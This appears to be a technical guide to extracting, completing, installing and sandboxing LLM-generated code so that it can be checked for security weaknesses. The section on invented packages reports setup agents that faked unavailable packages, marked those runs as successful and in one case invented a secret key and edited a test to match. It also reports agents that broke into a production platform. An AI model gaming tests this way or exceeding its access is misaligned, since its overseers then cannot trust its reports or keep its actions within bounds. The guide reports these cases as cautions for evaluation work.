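3. If the check fails, or if the answer has several blocks, send a follow-up that begins "Only output the python code and nothing else". The original request and answer stay in the conversation. Allow two such attempts.
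4. If both fail, discard the answer and generate a new one from the original request. After three failed answers in a row, a person has to resolve the problem.
5. If a scanner then reports a syntax problem in code that parsed, return to the follow-up request, and generate a new answer if the problem persists.

The follow-up has an advantage because the model can use its own explanation. For the database answer, it would probably return the corrected query and add the import. If an answer has only one block, however, the procedure ignores the prose, so an import named only in the prose is lost and the parser doesn't detect that it is missing.

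The disadvantage is that the model can change the code while reassembling it. In a separate experiment, Bruni and colleagues reduced vulnerable samples by 64.7% by asking GPT-4o to review its code for security problems and then improve it. The extraction request doesn't mention security, so its effect is probably much smaller. A grader can estimate how much the code changed by counting the lines in the second answer that don't occur in the first. Generating new answers when extraction fails also shifts the sample towards code that is easy to extract.

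*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* takes the last block. Its comparison of rules might suggest that the choice hardly matters, because the last-block and any-block rules gave 33.10% and 33.12% valid code for the model with the bracket problem, a difference of about ten answers out of 53,888.

The model had little opportunity to write answers with several parts because the tasks asked for short Python functions. Only 222 of the answers had more than 40 characters of text outside their code blocks. When an answer has a single block, choosing the first, the last or any block gives the same code.

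The comparison also measures only whether the code parses. All four blocks in the database answer parse, so the answer would count as valid under both rules even though its last block contains no program. A better test would use only answers with several blocks, have people label the relations, and count how many security findings each rule adds or loses.

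## Preparing an incomplete program for static analysis

The code a grader assembles from an answer may still use functions, classes or libraries that the answer never defines. The grader can analyze the code as it is, invent declarations for the missing parts, or try to work out which real types and libraries the code needs. Each choice can add or remove security findings.

### Partial programs and broken syntax

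Gupta, Mehrotra and Purandare (2020), in *JCoffee*, define a partial program as a piece of a complete program that is unlikely to have syntax errors but may refer to classes, methods and variables that only the rest of the program declares. This line of Python is an example:

```python
total = price * quantity + shipping(address)
```

The line parses even though `price`, `quantity`, `shipping` and `address` are undefined. Without its last parenthesis it would not parse, and no added declaration could fix that.

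A grader can complete a partial program by adding code around the model's lines without changing them, so a finding in one of those lines still applies to the answer. Fixing broken syntax, however, requires changing the lines being assessed.

Valid syntax can still be ambiguous. In Java, `Foo.baz()` may call a method of a class named `Foo` or of an object stored in a variable named `Foo`. Gupta and colleagues point out that no algorithm can correctly resolve every such ambiguity, so any tool that completes partial programs has to guess sometimes.

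### How often parts are missing

Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, studied code from the same public archive of ChatGPT conversations that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used. They ran a standard code checker for each of five languages on 63,685 snippets from the first answers in the conversations. The models are old, so the rates for current ones may differ. For four of the languages, the checkers often reported missing parts:

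| Language | Missing parts (share of snippets) | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Undefined variable, 30.8%; import error, 20.8% | 8.0% |
| JavaScript | Undefined variable, 75.3% | 14.4% |
| C++ | System header not found, 41.1% | 9.4% |
| C# | Unknown type or namespace, 49.2%; unknown name, 24.3% | Not listed |

For Java, the team used a checker that mostly looks at style, and its most frequent complaints were about comments and design.

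Missing parts are far more common than syntax errors in this table, but several of the figures depend on the checker's setup as well as on the code. Pylint, the Python checker, reports an import error when it can't load a module, even for a correct `import numpy` if NumPy isn't installed. If the model omits the import line, Pylint reports an undefined variable instead.

The C++ figure has a similar problem. Cppcheck gives this warning when it can't find a header that the code names in an `#include` line, but Zhong and colleagues interpret the figure as headers that the model left out. In JavaScript, the checker can report `document`, which every browser provides, as undefined if it isn't configured for browser code. The share of snippets that are actually missing something is therefore probably lower than the table suggests.

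The Python figures also use different bases, so they are not all directly comparable. In conversations with several turns, undefined variables rose from 23.5% at the first turn to 32.8% at the fifth, while import errors fell from 48.3% to 44.6%. The table's 20.8% for import errors covers the first answers of all conversations, including those with only one turn. Comparing it with the fifth-turn rate of 44.6% would wrongly suggest that import errors doubled during a conversation.

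Zhong and colleagues suggest that import errors fell because the model gradually added missing imports. This explanation is doubtful because, as Pylint defines the error, adding an import line can cause an import error but can't fix one. The rise in undefined variables is easier to explain, since later answers often contain only the code that changed and rely on code from earlier turns. The team found no significant change over the turns for C++ or JavaScript.

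The study's comparison figures for human-written Python are shares of all errors, not of snippets, so they can't show whether people or models leave out more. The abstract of an early version gives 83.4% as the share of Python snippets with undefined variables, but that is the share with names that break a style convention.

### Analyzing the code as it is

The safest approach is to add nothing to the incomplete program, and this is enough to detect many weaknesses. CodeShield, for example, uses regular expressions and Semgrep rules to look for banned calls. Semgrep is a scanner whose rules resemble the code they match.

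But even a simple pattern can depend on a missing line. Suppose the grader is checking for uses of MD5, and the answer calls `md5(password)` but leaves out `from hashlib import md5`. The call could refer to any function named `md5`. A rule that looks for the full name `hashlib.md5` won't match it, and a looser rule would also match a harmless function with the same name.

Fragments with broken syntax need an error-tolerant parser. Tree-sitter, which many code editors use, builds a syntax tree even when the code has syntax errors. When it reaches text that doesn't fit the grammar, it either treats a symbol as missing or skips some of the text and marks it as an error. It then continues with the rest of the file.

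A scanner can use such a tree to check the undamaged parts. But a missing brace can make the parser attach later statements to the wrong function, and rules may not match inside the text the parser skipped. The grader should record how much of the code lies in the marked regions, because a clean result means little if half the program was in one of them.

A grader can also look up the outside components that a fragment refers to, such as packages, web addresses, GitHub accounts and plugins for automated build services. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) presents SSCGuard, a tool that checks these components in an answer. Li and Gao turned questions from Stack Overflow into 439,138 prompts for four GPT and Llama models.

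All four models referred to packages, domains and accounts that don't exist, and most of the build plugins they recommended were invented. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it, and anyone who then follows the model's instructions will install that code. Li and Gao also found references to real components with known vulnerabilities and to outdated components that had moved or disappeared.

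This kind of check suits incomplete code because it needs only the name. However, the name in an import line can differ from the name of the package. For example, `import cv2` loads a package called `opencv-python`. A lookup that ignores this would report real packages as invented. The result can also change if someone registers an invented name after the model suggested it, so the grader should record the date of the lookup.

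### When an analyzer stays silent

Security scanners usually don't warn about a missing definition, because ordinary projects contain many calls to code outside the scanned files. If a data-flow analyzer can't determine what a function does, it has to assume either that untrusted input passes through to the function's result, which causes false alarms, or that it doesn't, which hides weaknesses.

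Parse errors are easier to detect, but a script can still overlook them because Semgrep and CodeQL keep them separate from security findings. Semgrep can scan the part of a file it parsed and list the file as partially scanned. CodeQL reads Python and JavaScript directly from the source. For Java, it traditionally had to observe a build, but it now also has a mode that works without one, using the dependencies it can find.

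This behavior varies by language, version and settings, so a grader should test it before the main run:

1. Take a small complete program with a weakness that the tool finds.
2. Delete the import that the weakness depends on, and scan again.
3. Restore the import, delete a helper function through which the data passes, and scan again.
4. Restore the helper, remove a bracket from an unrelated function, and scan again.

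For each version, the grader notes whether the output still included the finding and whether it contained any warning. If the finding disappears without a warning, a clean report is unreliable when that kind of code is missing.

### Adding stubs from compiler errors

Tools that work on compiled code can't process a partial program at all, so the grader has to complete it first. JCoffee, the tool that Gupta and colleagues built for Java, uses the compiler's error messages to find out what is missing:

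1. If the fragment is only a method or a few statements, put it inside a dummy class and, where necessary, a dummy method.
2. Run the Java compiler and collect its errors.
3. For each error, add a declaration or change one that the tool added earlier.
4. Compile again, and repeat until there are no errors or the tool reaches its limit.

This class closely follows their example, with different names:

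```java
class Office {
    void run() {
        Printer printer = new Printer();
        printer.title = "Sales";
        printer.show(printer.load());
    }
}
```

The compiler reports that it can't find the class `Printer`, its variable `title` or its methods `load` and `show`. The code assigns text to `title`, so the tool declares it as a `String`. Nothing in the code shows what `load` returns, except that `show` has to accept it. The tool therefore invents a class called `UNKNOWN` and adds stubs like these below the original code:

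```java
class Printer {
    public String title;
    public UNKNOWN load() { return null; }
    public void show(UNKNOWN item) {}
}

class UNKNOWN {
}
```

Repeated compiling is necessary because some errors appear only after the tool has fixed others. A later error can also show that an earlier declaration was wrong. For example, the tool may first declare a missing name as an ordinary class. If the compiler then reports an error in the `catch` clause that uses it, the tool changes it to an exception class.

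Gupta and colleagues tested JCoffee on 9,133 fragments of open-source Java, from 3 to 920 lines long. Fewer than 1% compiled at the start, and some produced as many as 291 errors. With a limit of ten rounds, 8,220 (90%) compiled. Among these, 91.3% needed at most five rounds, and the average time was 1.64 seconds.

The fragments that still failed often contained inner classes, lambda expressions (short unnamed functions) or generics, which let a class such as `List` hold different types of item. These features are common in modern Java, so the success rate on code from current models could be lower. The test also used code that people had written for working projects, whereas a model may write contradictory code that no stub can repair.

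The study's accuracy figure measures only how often JCoffee chose the same types as a person. The team completed 30 random fragments by hand, and their types matched JCoffee's in 93.3% of cases. In the rest, a person could be more precise. In one fragment, a method called `size()` supplied the number of bytes to copy. A programmer would guess that it returns an integer, but JCoffee used `UNKNOWN` because it does not use the meaning of names.

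The comparison didn't cover what the methods do. The added methods were empty or returned a placeholder value, even in fragments where every type was right. The team also didn't run a security analyzer on the completed code, so a grader can't tell from the 93.3% how many findings would remain.

### Inferring the real types and imports

Stubs are unnecessary when the missing part is a public library that the grader can install. But the same short name often occurs in several libraries, and an answer without import lines leaves the intended library unspecified. In *Prompt-tuned Code Language Model as a Neural Knowledge Base for Type Inference*, Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) give the example of `URL`, the name of a class in both Java's standard library and a Google web toolkit. They note that tools for finding vulnerabilities don't work well without accurate types.

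A constraint-based tool chooses by elimination, searching a database of libraries and removing every candidate that doesn't fit how the code uses the name. In *iJTyper*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a fragment with the expression `Document.get().getBody()`. The database contained nine classes called `Document`. At least two have a `get()` method, but only one of those returns something that has a `getBody()` method. The constraints are therefore enough to identify the class, but SnR, the tool they tested, didn't follow the chain that far and gave no answer.

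The alternative is to predict the type from the surrounding text. Huang and colleagues trained a language model to fill in the missing part of each name. The model works on code that doesn't parse and always gives an answer, but the answer may contradict the code or name a class that doesn't exist.

Chen and colleagues combined the two methods in a system called iJTyper. It runs SnR first and writes the types it finds into the code, which gives the language model more context. The model's suggestions then shorten the list of candidates for SnR, and the two alternate until the results are stable. The table gives the share of names for which each method found the right type. The longer snippets averaged 28 lines, and the short ones had fewer than three.

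| Method | Longer snippets | Short snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Language model by Huang and colleagues | 65.90% | 65.08% |
| SnR | 90.00% | 84.88% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 94.06% | 92.01% |
| iJTyper | 97.31% | 92.52% |

Huang and colleagues had reported an accuracy of 91% for their own model. Chen and colleagues explain that the model often ranks the right type second or third, and the table counts only the top suggestion. The stricter measure is the relevant one for a security grader, because the analyzer needs a single type for each name. GPT-3.5, a general model that is now obsolete, almost matched a specialized system that took 104 seconds per longer snippet.

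An accuracy of 97% per name still leaves many programs with an error. If errors were independent, a program with ten such names would have every name right about 76% of the time. Not every error matters for security. SnR often confused `java.util.Date` with `java.sql.Date`, which would rarely affect a finding. Confusing a database class with another class would affect findings, because many rules apply only to calls on specific classes.

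### Letting a language model complete the program

*ZS4C* prompts a language model ten times for the missing import lines and keeps the most common list. It then compiles the program. If that fails, it returns the errors to the model and asks for the full code with only the imports corrected.

Using GPT-4o, this produced programs that compiled for 254 of 267 Java snippets from Stack Overflow (95.1%). Using GPT-3.5, it did so for 234 (87.6%). SnR did so for 168 (62.9%), according to the files its developers released, though their paper reports 73.8%. In a second test using GPT-4o, 514 of 539 Python snippets ran.

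Fewer of the programs had the right imports. With GPT-3.5, the import list matched the reference exactly for 202 of the 267 Java snippets, so at least about 30 programs compiled with a different list. Some of these only had an unnecessary import, but others used a different class from the one the code was written for.

The system also sometimes changed the code it was supposed to complete. The team examined 29 programs that compiled only after GPT-3.5 had received the compiler's errors. In 26 of them, the model had added or corrected imports. In the other three, it had altered the program itself, despite instructions not to. In one case, the compiler couldn't resolve the type of a variable called `table`, and the model deleted the variable.

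A deletion like this is a serious problem for a security grader. If the compiler rejects an unknown library call that contains the weakness, deleting the call produces a program that compiles and passes the scan.

Classes from the user's own project caused the most failures. Of the 33 programs that GPT-3.5 couldn't complete, 14 failed because the code gave only a class name. One used a class called `UserGroup`, which the original programmer had presumably written. The model added an import for it from Hibernate, a real database library that has no such class. The compiler rejected the import, and in later rounds the model kept removing it and adding it back. The team suggests using empty stubs for such classes, but the ban on changing the code had ruled them out.

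Invented imports also interfere with checks such as SSCGuard's. If the completing model adds a package that doesn't exist, a grader who looks up names in the finished program will attribute the mistake to the model under assessment. The grader should look up names in the original answer instead.

As with extraction, it is safer to limit what the model writes. Here, the model writes only import lines and stubs, and an ordinary program adds them to the original code. If the model has to return the full program, the grader can apply the same verbatim check as before.

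### How completion changes a finding

Even a completion that leaves every original line intact can decide whether the analyzer finds a weakness. Suppose an answer contains this Java method for downloading a report:

```java
void download(HttpServletRequest request, HttpServletResponse response)
        throws IOException {
    String name = Params.get(request, "file");
    Path path = Paths.get("/srv/reports/" + name);
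    Files.copy(path, response.getOutputStream());
}
```

The answer doesn't define `Params`. If its `get` method returns the file name exactly as the visitor sent it, a visitor can request a name that leads out of the reports folder. A compiler-driven tool would add something like this:

```java
class Params {
    static String get(HttpServletRequest request, String key) {
        return null;
    }
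}
```

The program now compiles, but the stub for `Params.get` returns a constant regardless of the visitor's input, which breaks the data flow that the analyzer was meant to follow. The analyzer treats the method under analysis as always opening `/srv/reports/null`, so it finds nothing to report.

The stub can harm the analysis even more if the grader hasn't installed the library that defines `HttpServletRequest`. JCoffee works on the assumption that only Java's standard types are available, so it would create a class with that name too. The analyzer's rules treat the real class as a source of untrusted input, but they don't apply to the created one because it belongs to a different package. The grader should therefore install every public library the code is likely to use and write stubs only for what remains.

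A guessed type can have the opposite effect. In this method, nothing declares `index`:

```java
void search(HttpServletRequest request) throws Exception {
    String term = request.getParameter("q");
    index.execute("title " + term);
}
```

A tool that looks for a type with a suitable `execute` method may choose `java.sql.Statement`, which sends commands to a database. The program compiles, and the analyzer reports an SQL injection. But in the user's project, `index` could be an object that searches a list of titles in memory, with no database involved. The table shows how much depends on the completion:

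| Missing part | What the grader adds | Finding | When the result is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Params.get` | A stub that returns `null` | None | The real method rejects unsafe names |
| `Params.get` | A stub that returns the visitor's input | Unsafe file path | The real method does the same |
| `index` | The type `java.sql.Statement` | SQL injection | `index` sends its text to a database |
| `index` | A stub with an empty `execute` method | None | `index` only searches a list |

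The prose may answer the question. If it describes `Params.get` as "your existing function that only accepts known report names", the first row applies, and the grader can keep the clean result with a note that it depends on that function.

Without such a hint, the grader can complete the program twice, first with missing functions that return constants and then with ones that return data from their arguments. If the analyzer reports the same findings for both versions, the result probably doesn't depend on what the missing functions return. If a finding appears only in the second version, the grader should record that it depends on code outside the answer.

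Many data-flow analyzers let the user declare that a function passes data from its arguments to its result, which has the same effect as a stub. Neither method covers a missing function that takes no arguments and reads the untrusted input itself, such as `readUpload()`. The grader has to mark that function's result as untrusted separately.

When a type is uncertain, the grader can run the analyzer once for each plausible candidate, as it can for a snippet whose language is uncertain. This is manageable for one or two names. With many more, testing only the names that receive outside input or appear in security rules is more practical.

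### Why a successful compile proves little

A compiler checks that each use of a name agrees with its declaration. In a program from a single author, that agreement is useful evidence, because the author wrote the declarations to describe what the code does. In a completed program, the tool wrote the missing declarations to satisfy the compiler, so their agreement with the rest of the code gives no information about the library or project that the model's code refers to.

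The compiler also doesn't check most of what determines a program's behaviour. `Params.get` has the same types whether it returns `null`, the visitor's input or a checked file name, so all three versions compile. A program also compiles after someone deletes a whole statement, as long as no later code needs it. The share of programs that compile is therefore a fair measure of how many answers a tool can process, but a poor measure of accuracy, because a tool can raise it by deleting difficult code.

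Type accuracy is better evidence, but calculating it requires the correct types, which Chen and colleagues had for their snippets. A model's answer may have no correct types to compare with, because the missing code may never have existed. Without them, a grader can verify only that the original lines are unchanged, that each added library exists and contains the functions the code calls, and that the findings stay the same under other reasonable completions.

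## Preparing a reassembled program to run in a sandbox

Code that parses, or even compiles, often can't run. Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues (2025), in *SandboxEval*, asked three small Code Llama models to write short Python test programs. On average, 16% of the results had valid syntax, rising to 40% once the team removed the explanatory text around the code. Most of the valid programs still weren't ready to run, often because they lacked imports or used dummy arguments. Current models write much better code, but even a flawless program may depend on files and services that aren't in the answer.

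### What a running program needs

| Requirement | Example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A line that calls the main function | The run ends at once, with no output |
| Dependencies at compatible versions | The library that an import line names | An error at the import, or later at a call that has changed |
| Input | A command-line argument or typed text | A crash, or a program that waits until the time limit |
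| Files | A settings file | A crash, or a silent switch to default settings |
| Services | A database or a web service | A connection error |
| Permissions | The right to write to a folder | A permission error |

The grader can use the examples set aside during reassembly as the entry point. If the answer contains no usage examples, the grader has to write a call and record it as an addition. Web applications need more than a call, because their functions run only when a request arrives.

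Compile-time stubs are seldom good enough here, because a running program may crash as soon as it uses the `null` that a stub returns.

### A script with three things missing

Suppose a user asks for a script that counts the lines in a log file that contain a certain word, and the model replies with this:

```python
import os
import sys
import yaml

with open("settings.yml") as f:
    settings = yaml.load(f)

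log = sys.argv[1]
with open(log) as f:
    hits = [line for line in f if settings["keyword"] in line]

print(len(hits), "matching lines")
if settings["delete_after"]:
    os.remove(log)
```

The grader wants to know whether the script ever deletes the user's log. In a fresh sandbox, the problems appear one at a time:

1. Python reports that it has no module named `yaml`. The package that provides it is PyYAML, so the grader installs that.
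2. The script can't find `settings.yml`. The answer doesn't show the file, but the code reads two settings from it. The grader creates a file with `keyword: ERROR` and `delete_after: false`.
3. The call to `yaml.load` fails because PyYAML 6 requires a second argument. Version 5.4.1 accepts the call with a warning, so the grader installs that under Python 3.9.
4. The script crashes at `sys.argv[1]` because it expects the name of a log file. The grader writes a three-line log, two of whose lines contain "ERROR", and passes its name.
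5. The script prints "2 matching lines" and exits. The log is still there.

The third step requires choosing which version of PyYAML to install. A user who installs it today gets version 6 and the same crash, so a grader who measures whether answers work should record the crash. A grader who wants to know what the script does can use the older version and say so in the report. Very old versions let a tampered settings file run code by default, so the choice of version can create a weakness.

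The fifth step depends on a value that the grader made up. With `delete_after: true`, the script deletes the log.

### Finding the right packages

The simplest tools, such as pipreqs, read the import lines and look up a package for each. They don't determine which versions work together or what other packages those packages need. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) notes that JavaScript packages have an average of 79 direct and indirect dependencies, and that models write valid code without specifying all the dependencies needed to run it.

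More thorough tools keep a database of packages and their versions. *PCREQ* (2025) describes several, including PyEGo, which extracts the imports and syntax from the code and then searches for a set of versions that satisfies every constraint. The syntax can reveal which version of Python the code needs.

*The Last Dependency Crusade* (2025) presents PLLM, which has a language model guess the Python version and then tests the neighboring versions too. Some of the short public programs in its test set cannot be fixed because they import modules that have since been withdrawn. Simply asking Claude, a stronger model, did not replace PLLM. Claude solved 15 of the programs on which PLLM failed, but older tools had already solved all 15. It solved none of the programs that only PLLM could handle, and it often invented version numbers or misused import names.

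Recent systems use an agent that installs packages, checks the result and tries again. *HerAgent* (2026) reports that its agent succeeded on 42 of 96 Python repositories on the first attempt, while GPT-5 alone succeeded on 9 in five attempts. The test used Pyright, which looks for missing imports without running the code.

Such checks can be far too lenient. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a finding from work on SetupX, another setup agent, that 90% of repositories passed a Pyright check but only 38% passed when the container imported the packages. Repo2Run, a third agent, has a reported success rate of 86%, but its check only requires Python to load the test files and list the tests, which don't have to pass.

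SetupX's stricter check also tries the documented commands, and Matter gives its pass rate as 92%, against 73% for Claude Code. *SetupX* (2026) rates only 19 of the 100 repositories in that test as highly difficult. All these results are for repositories, which usually come with documentation and tests. A snippet has fewer dependencies but gives an agent much less information to work from.

### When an agent invents the package

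Agents can also get past a missing package by writing a fake one. In a student project at Uppsala University, Matter built small repositories that needed a package the agent could not legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a private server. If the tests passed, the agent must have faked the package or changed the tests.

SetupX resorted to faking in all 16 runs where its prompt had no rule against it, and in 15 of 24 runs where the prompt explicitly forbade it. Both SetupX and Repo2Run usually marked faked runs as successful. In a real repository that Matter had modified, SetupX invented a secret key and edited the test to match it.

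The best remedy combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem. With it, neither of two models cheated in any of 16 runs in a simple agent that Matter built for the purpose. The sample is small, and applying the remedy to Repo2Run also required a prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests.

A fake package can hide a weakness just as a bad stub can, so the agent should propose only a list of packages and versions for an ordinary installer to fetch. If the installer can't find a package, the grader records it as missing.

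### Supplying values while the code runs

No installer can supply functions and values from the user's own project. Suppose an answer contains only this fragment:

```python
if older_than(log, days=90):
    os.remove(log)
```

Nothing defines `older_than` or `log`, and the fragment doesn't import `os`. Souza and Pradel (2023), in *LExecutor*, handle such code by supplying values during the run:

1. Before the run, LExecutor wraps every variable read, attribute read and function call in a helper function.
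2. The helper first tries the original operation.
3. If something is missing, the helper sends its name and the surrounding code to a small neural model. Souza and Pradel trained the model on values recorded while the test suites of five Python projects ran.
4. The model picks one of 23 kinds of value, such as "non-empty string", and the helper inserts a fixed value of that kind. Every non-empty string is `"a"`.

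LExecutor doesn't add imports, so it would probably replace `os` with a dummy object. The second line would then run without deleting anything. If the fragment imported `os`, the real function would look for a file named `a` and crash, because LExecutor prevents only the errors that missing names cause.

Souza and Pradel report that the model predicts realistic values with 79.5% to 98.2% accuracy. The highest accuracy is for five guesses among only 12 kinds of value. With one guess among 23 kinds, the better model was right 80.1% of the time. The functions in their test had 13 missing values on average, so if errors were independent, the model would get all 13 right only about 6% of the time. Some errors are harmless, such as predicting a tuple instead of a list.

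*SelfPiCo* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the fixed values with code from a language model. The model writes a definition for the missing name, and SelfPiCo executes the definition to check it. If execution fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times, before SelfPiCo falls back on a dummy value. One weakness is that the model receives only the line with the missing name. In one test it supplied an empty list, and a later line that looked up an item in the list crashed.

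Treefix doesn't intervene during the run. It generates a prefix, which is code placed above the fragment to define what is missing. For the example, this might be:

```python
import os
log = "old.log"

def older_than(path, days):
    return False
```

*Treefix* (Souza and Pradel, 2025) generates prefixes in three rounds. It first lists the undefined names and prompts a language model for ten prefixes. It then runs each prefix and sends any error back to the model so that the model can correct the prefix. Finally, it marks the lines that haven't run and prompts the model for prefixes that reach them. Here, it would mark `os.remove(log)`, and the model would probably change `False` to `True`.

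The deletion would still fail because `old.log` doesn't exist. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentExecutor*, criticize Treefix for having no access to the environment. Their first agent can install packages and create files. A second refines the prefixes, and a third writes a program that generates more.

The table gives the average share of lines that ran without crashing, in functions from open-source projects and in snippets from Stack Overflow:

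| Method | Open-source functions | Stack Overflow snippets |
|---|---|---|
| Code run unchanged | 4% | 44% |
| LExecutor | 52% | 65% |
| SelfPiCo, five runs combined | 73% | 83% |
| SelfPiCo, tested again for *Treefix* | 59% | 75% |
| Treefix, best single prefix | 76% | 72% |
| Treefix, several prefixes combined | 84% | 82% |
| AgentExecutor, best single prefix | 90% | 94% |

SelfPiCo's two rows differ partly because Xue and colleagues had to collect the samples again. The second test also used GPT-3.5 instead of their own model, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, since they had measured similar results with both. Treefix's lead over SelfPiCo on Stack Overflow snippets disappears if only Treefix's best single prefix is counted.

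All four tools are for Python and need valid syntax. None of these tests used code from model answers, and they measured only how much of the code ran, not whether it behaved as it would in the user's project.

### Four outcomes of a run

A grader who records only "ran" or "failed" loses most of what the sandbox can show. The log-counting script can produce four different outcomes:

| Outcome | In the example | What to do next |
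|---|---|---|
| Failed to start | `yaml` isn't installed | Repair the environment |
| Started and crashed | The settings file or the argument is missing | Find out whether the error comes from the missing context or the model's code |
| Ran without the behavior sought | The script prints its count and leaves the log alone | Check which lines didn't run, and vary the inputs |
| Showed the behavior | The log is gone | Record the inputs and added code that led to it |

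The boundary between the first two needs a definition, because Python executes imports like any other statement. Counting every error during the initial imports as a failure to start separates most installation problems from other errors.

The grader should check for the behavior before looking at how the run ended. A script that deletes the log has shown the behavior, even if it then crashes or runs until the time limit. Coverage figures can miss such behavior. Souza and Pradel count a line as executed only if it finishes without an error, so a line that sends a file and then fails to read the reply doesn't count. The sandbox therefore has to record file changes and attempted connections, as well as which lines ran.

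Crashes are hard to interpret when a tool has supplied some of the program's values. Souza and Pradel used one such tool, LExecutor, to compare functions before and after 1,635 code changes. In 1,055 cases, at least one version raised an error. They drew no conclusion from those cases, because an unrealistic value might have caused the error.

### Forced branches and unmet conditions

An injected value can trigger code that would never run in practice. If `older_than` returns `True`, the fragment deletes the log. But the user's project might archive every log after 30 days, so that none reaches 90 days. The sandbox would then show a deletion that can't happen in the project.

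Treefix and AgentExecutor make this more likely because both search for values that reach as many lines as possible. In one example from *Treefix*, the code handles a request to exit the program. To reach the handler, the language model wrote a stand-in function that only raises that request. It is unknown whether the real function ever does so.

Stand-ins can also remove a check. In another example, a test calls a function that should raise an error when two results differ. The generated stand-in accepts any two values, so the test can't fail. If the missing function checked passwords, a similar stand-in would accept any password.

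To measure how often supplied values cause false alarms, Xue and colleagues ran SelfPiCo on 100 pieces of code with no known errors. It reported type errors in 11, all caused by imprecise values.

*When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) argues that conclusions about incomplete code are correct only relative to an assumed completion. The accurate finding for the fragment is therefore "deletes the log if `older_than` returns true". As in static analysis, that condition stays in the record unless the prose shows whether it holds.

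The opposite error is to assume a program is harmless because nothing harmful happened when it ran. With `delete_after: false`, the log-counting script executes 10 of its 11 lines of code (91%) but skips the line that deletes the log. A tool with higher average coverage wouldn't help a grader if it still missed that line.

Ordinary programs contain many such conditions. A cleanup job may act only on the first day of the month, and a backup script only when the disk is nearly full. The sandbox can also prevent the behavior, for instance by blocking a download the program needs or stopping the program too early.

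The grader can list the lines that didn't run and look for the condition that guards each one. If a setting or an argument controls the condition, a second run with a different value takes little effort. If the condition depends on something the grader can't reproduce, the grader should record that the line never ran.

### Isolating the test environment

A sandbox needs testing before it receives untrusted code. Rabin and colleagues wrote 51 small Python programs that attempt or simulate actions a test environment may need to prevent, and ran them on an installation of Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in a separate container as an ordinary user, limits its time and resources, and blocks nearly all network traffic. It also uses gVisor, which puts an extra layer between the program and the host's operating system.

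| What the tests check | Number | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Reading system information | 10 | Code could read hardware details and environment variables, but not other users' details or processes |
| Reading folders and file details | 9 | Code could read many of them, within the container |
| Changing files and permissions | 17 | Code could write only to `/proc` and `/tmp` |
| Contacting the outside | 8 | Dyff blocked all of it |
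| Dangerous operations, such as filling the disk or shutting down the system | 7 | Dyff blocked all of them |

The most useful discovery was that some environment variables, which are settings a program can read from the system it runs on, contained keys and internal addresses. Untrusted code could have printed them, so the team then reviewed whether the container needed them.

When the team ran the tests directly on a research laptop, the attempts to communicate with the outside and force a shutdown succeeded. The team says many researchers run generated code on this kind of machine.

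The results for Dyff are less certain than they appear in the table. To avoid damage, the team often checked permissions or used a harmless substitute instead of carrying out the operation. For example, they assumed that a program without permission to change a file couldn't change it. The suite also covers only known actions on Linux, so passing it doesn't prove that a sandbox is secure.

A grader has to start isolation before the program runs, because installing a package can execute its code. Installation needs network access to fetch packages, so it should happen in its own container with no keys or private data. The grader can then disconnect the network, save a copy of the prepared environment and start every run from a fresh copy.

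Some programs reach the behavior in question only if a service is available. The grader can put a local stand-in inside the sandbox, such as an empty database or a small server that returns fixed replies. This keeps the run isolated, but the replies are also invented values, so they belong in the record with the others.

Matter cites a 2026 case in which agents with tasks that were impossible as configured broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a major AI platform. The case involved agents that chose their own actions, not snippets extracted from an answer.

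## Pseudocode and other text that no tool can execute

Stubs, installed packages and supplied values help only if the model wrote code in a real language. Some answers contain pseudocode instead, which follows no language's grammar. A model might answer a request for an account system like this:

```text
FUNCTION save_account(name, password)
    hashed ← hash the password
    store name and hashed in the accounts table
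END FUNCTION
```

Pseudocode keeps a program's steps, conditions and loops, and replaces most other details with English. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to remove typed variable declarations, exact syntax and calls to specific libraries when turning real code into pseudocode. Security rules depend heavily on those details, so no rule can determine whether "hash the password" means MD5, which is unsafe for passwords, or bcrypt, which suits them.

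Four other kinds of text can look similar but need different treatment:

| Kind of text | Example | What is wrong | What a tool would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | `hashed ← hash the password` | No language has this grammar | Someone to write the program |
| Partial program | `hashed = hash_password(password)` | It parses, but a definition is missing | An import or a stub |
| Broken code | `hashed = hash_password(password` | A parenthesis is missing | A correction |
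| Code in an unsupported language | A valid COBOL program | The grader has no COBOL analyzer | A different tool |
| Numbered plan in prose | "1. Hash the password. 2. Store it with the name." | It is ordinary English | Someone to write the program |

A plan can be as detailed as pseudocode. In *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had models write numbered plans that cover the data structures, control flow and main operations in order, but forbade code and pseudocode. These plans differ from pseudocode more in form than in content, so experiments with them are relevant to pseudocode, although they don't test it directly.

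Some teaching programs can run a fixed dialect of pseudocode. Text in such a dialect follows a grammar, so a grader should treat it as code in an unusual language.

### Three borderline cases

This Python contains one invented function:

```python
for photo in find_blurry_photos("holiday"):
    print(photo)
```

The code parses, so by definition it is a partial program, but all the difficult logic belongs in the missing function. A stub that returns an empty list would let the program run without showing how to detect blur. If the missing function only listed the files in a folder, the program would still count as partial, even though it would be nearly finished.

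The next example is valid Python, but its functions do nothing:

```python
def load_photos(folder):
    # read every image in the folder
    pass

def find_blurry(photos):
    # compare each image's sharpness with a threshold
    pass
```

The two `pass` lines do nothing when run, but the file would fail to parse without them because Python requires at least one statement in a function body. JavaScript accepts a body that contains only a comment. Once the outline parses, a scanner reports no issues in the file.

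The opposite happens with this definition of the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, neither of them negative:

```text
gcd(a, 0) = a
gcd(a, b) = gcd(b, a mod b)   if b > 0
```

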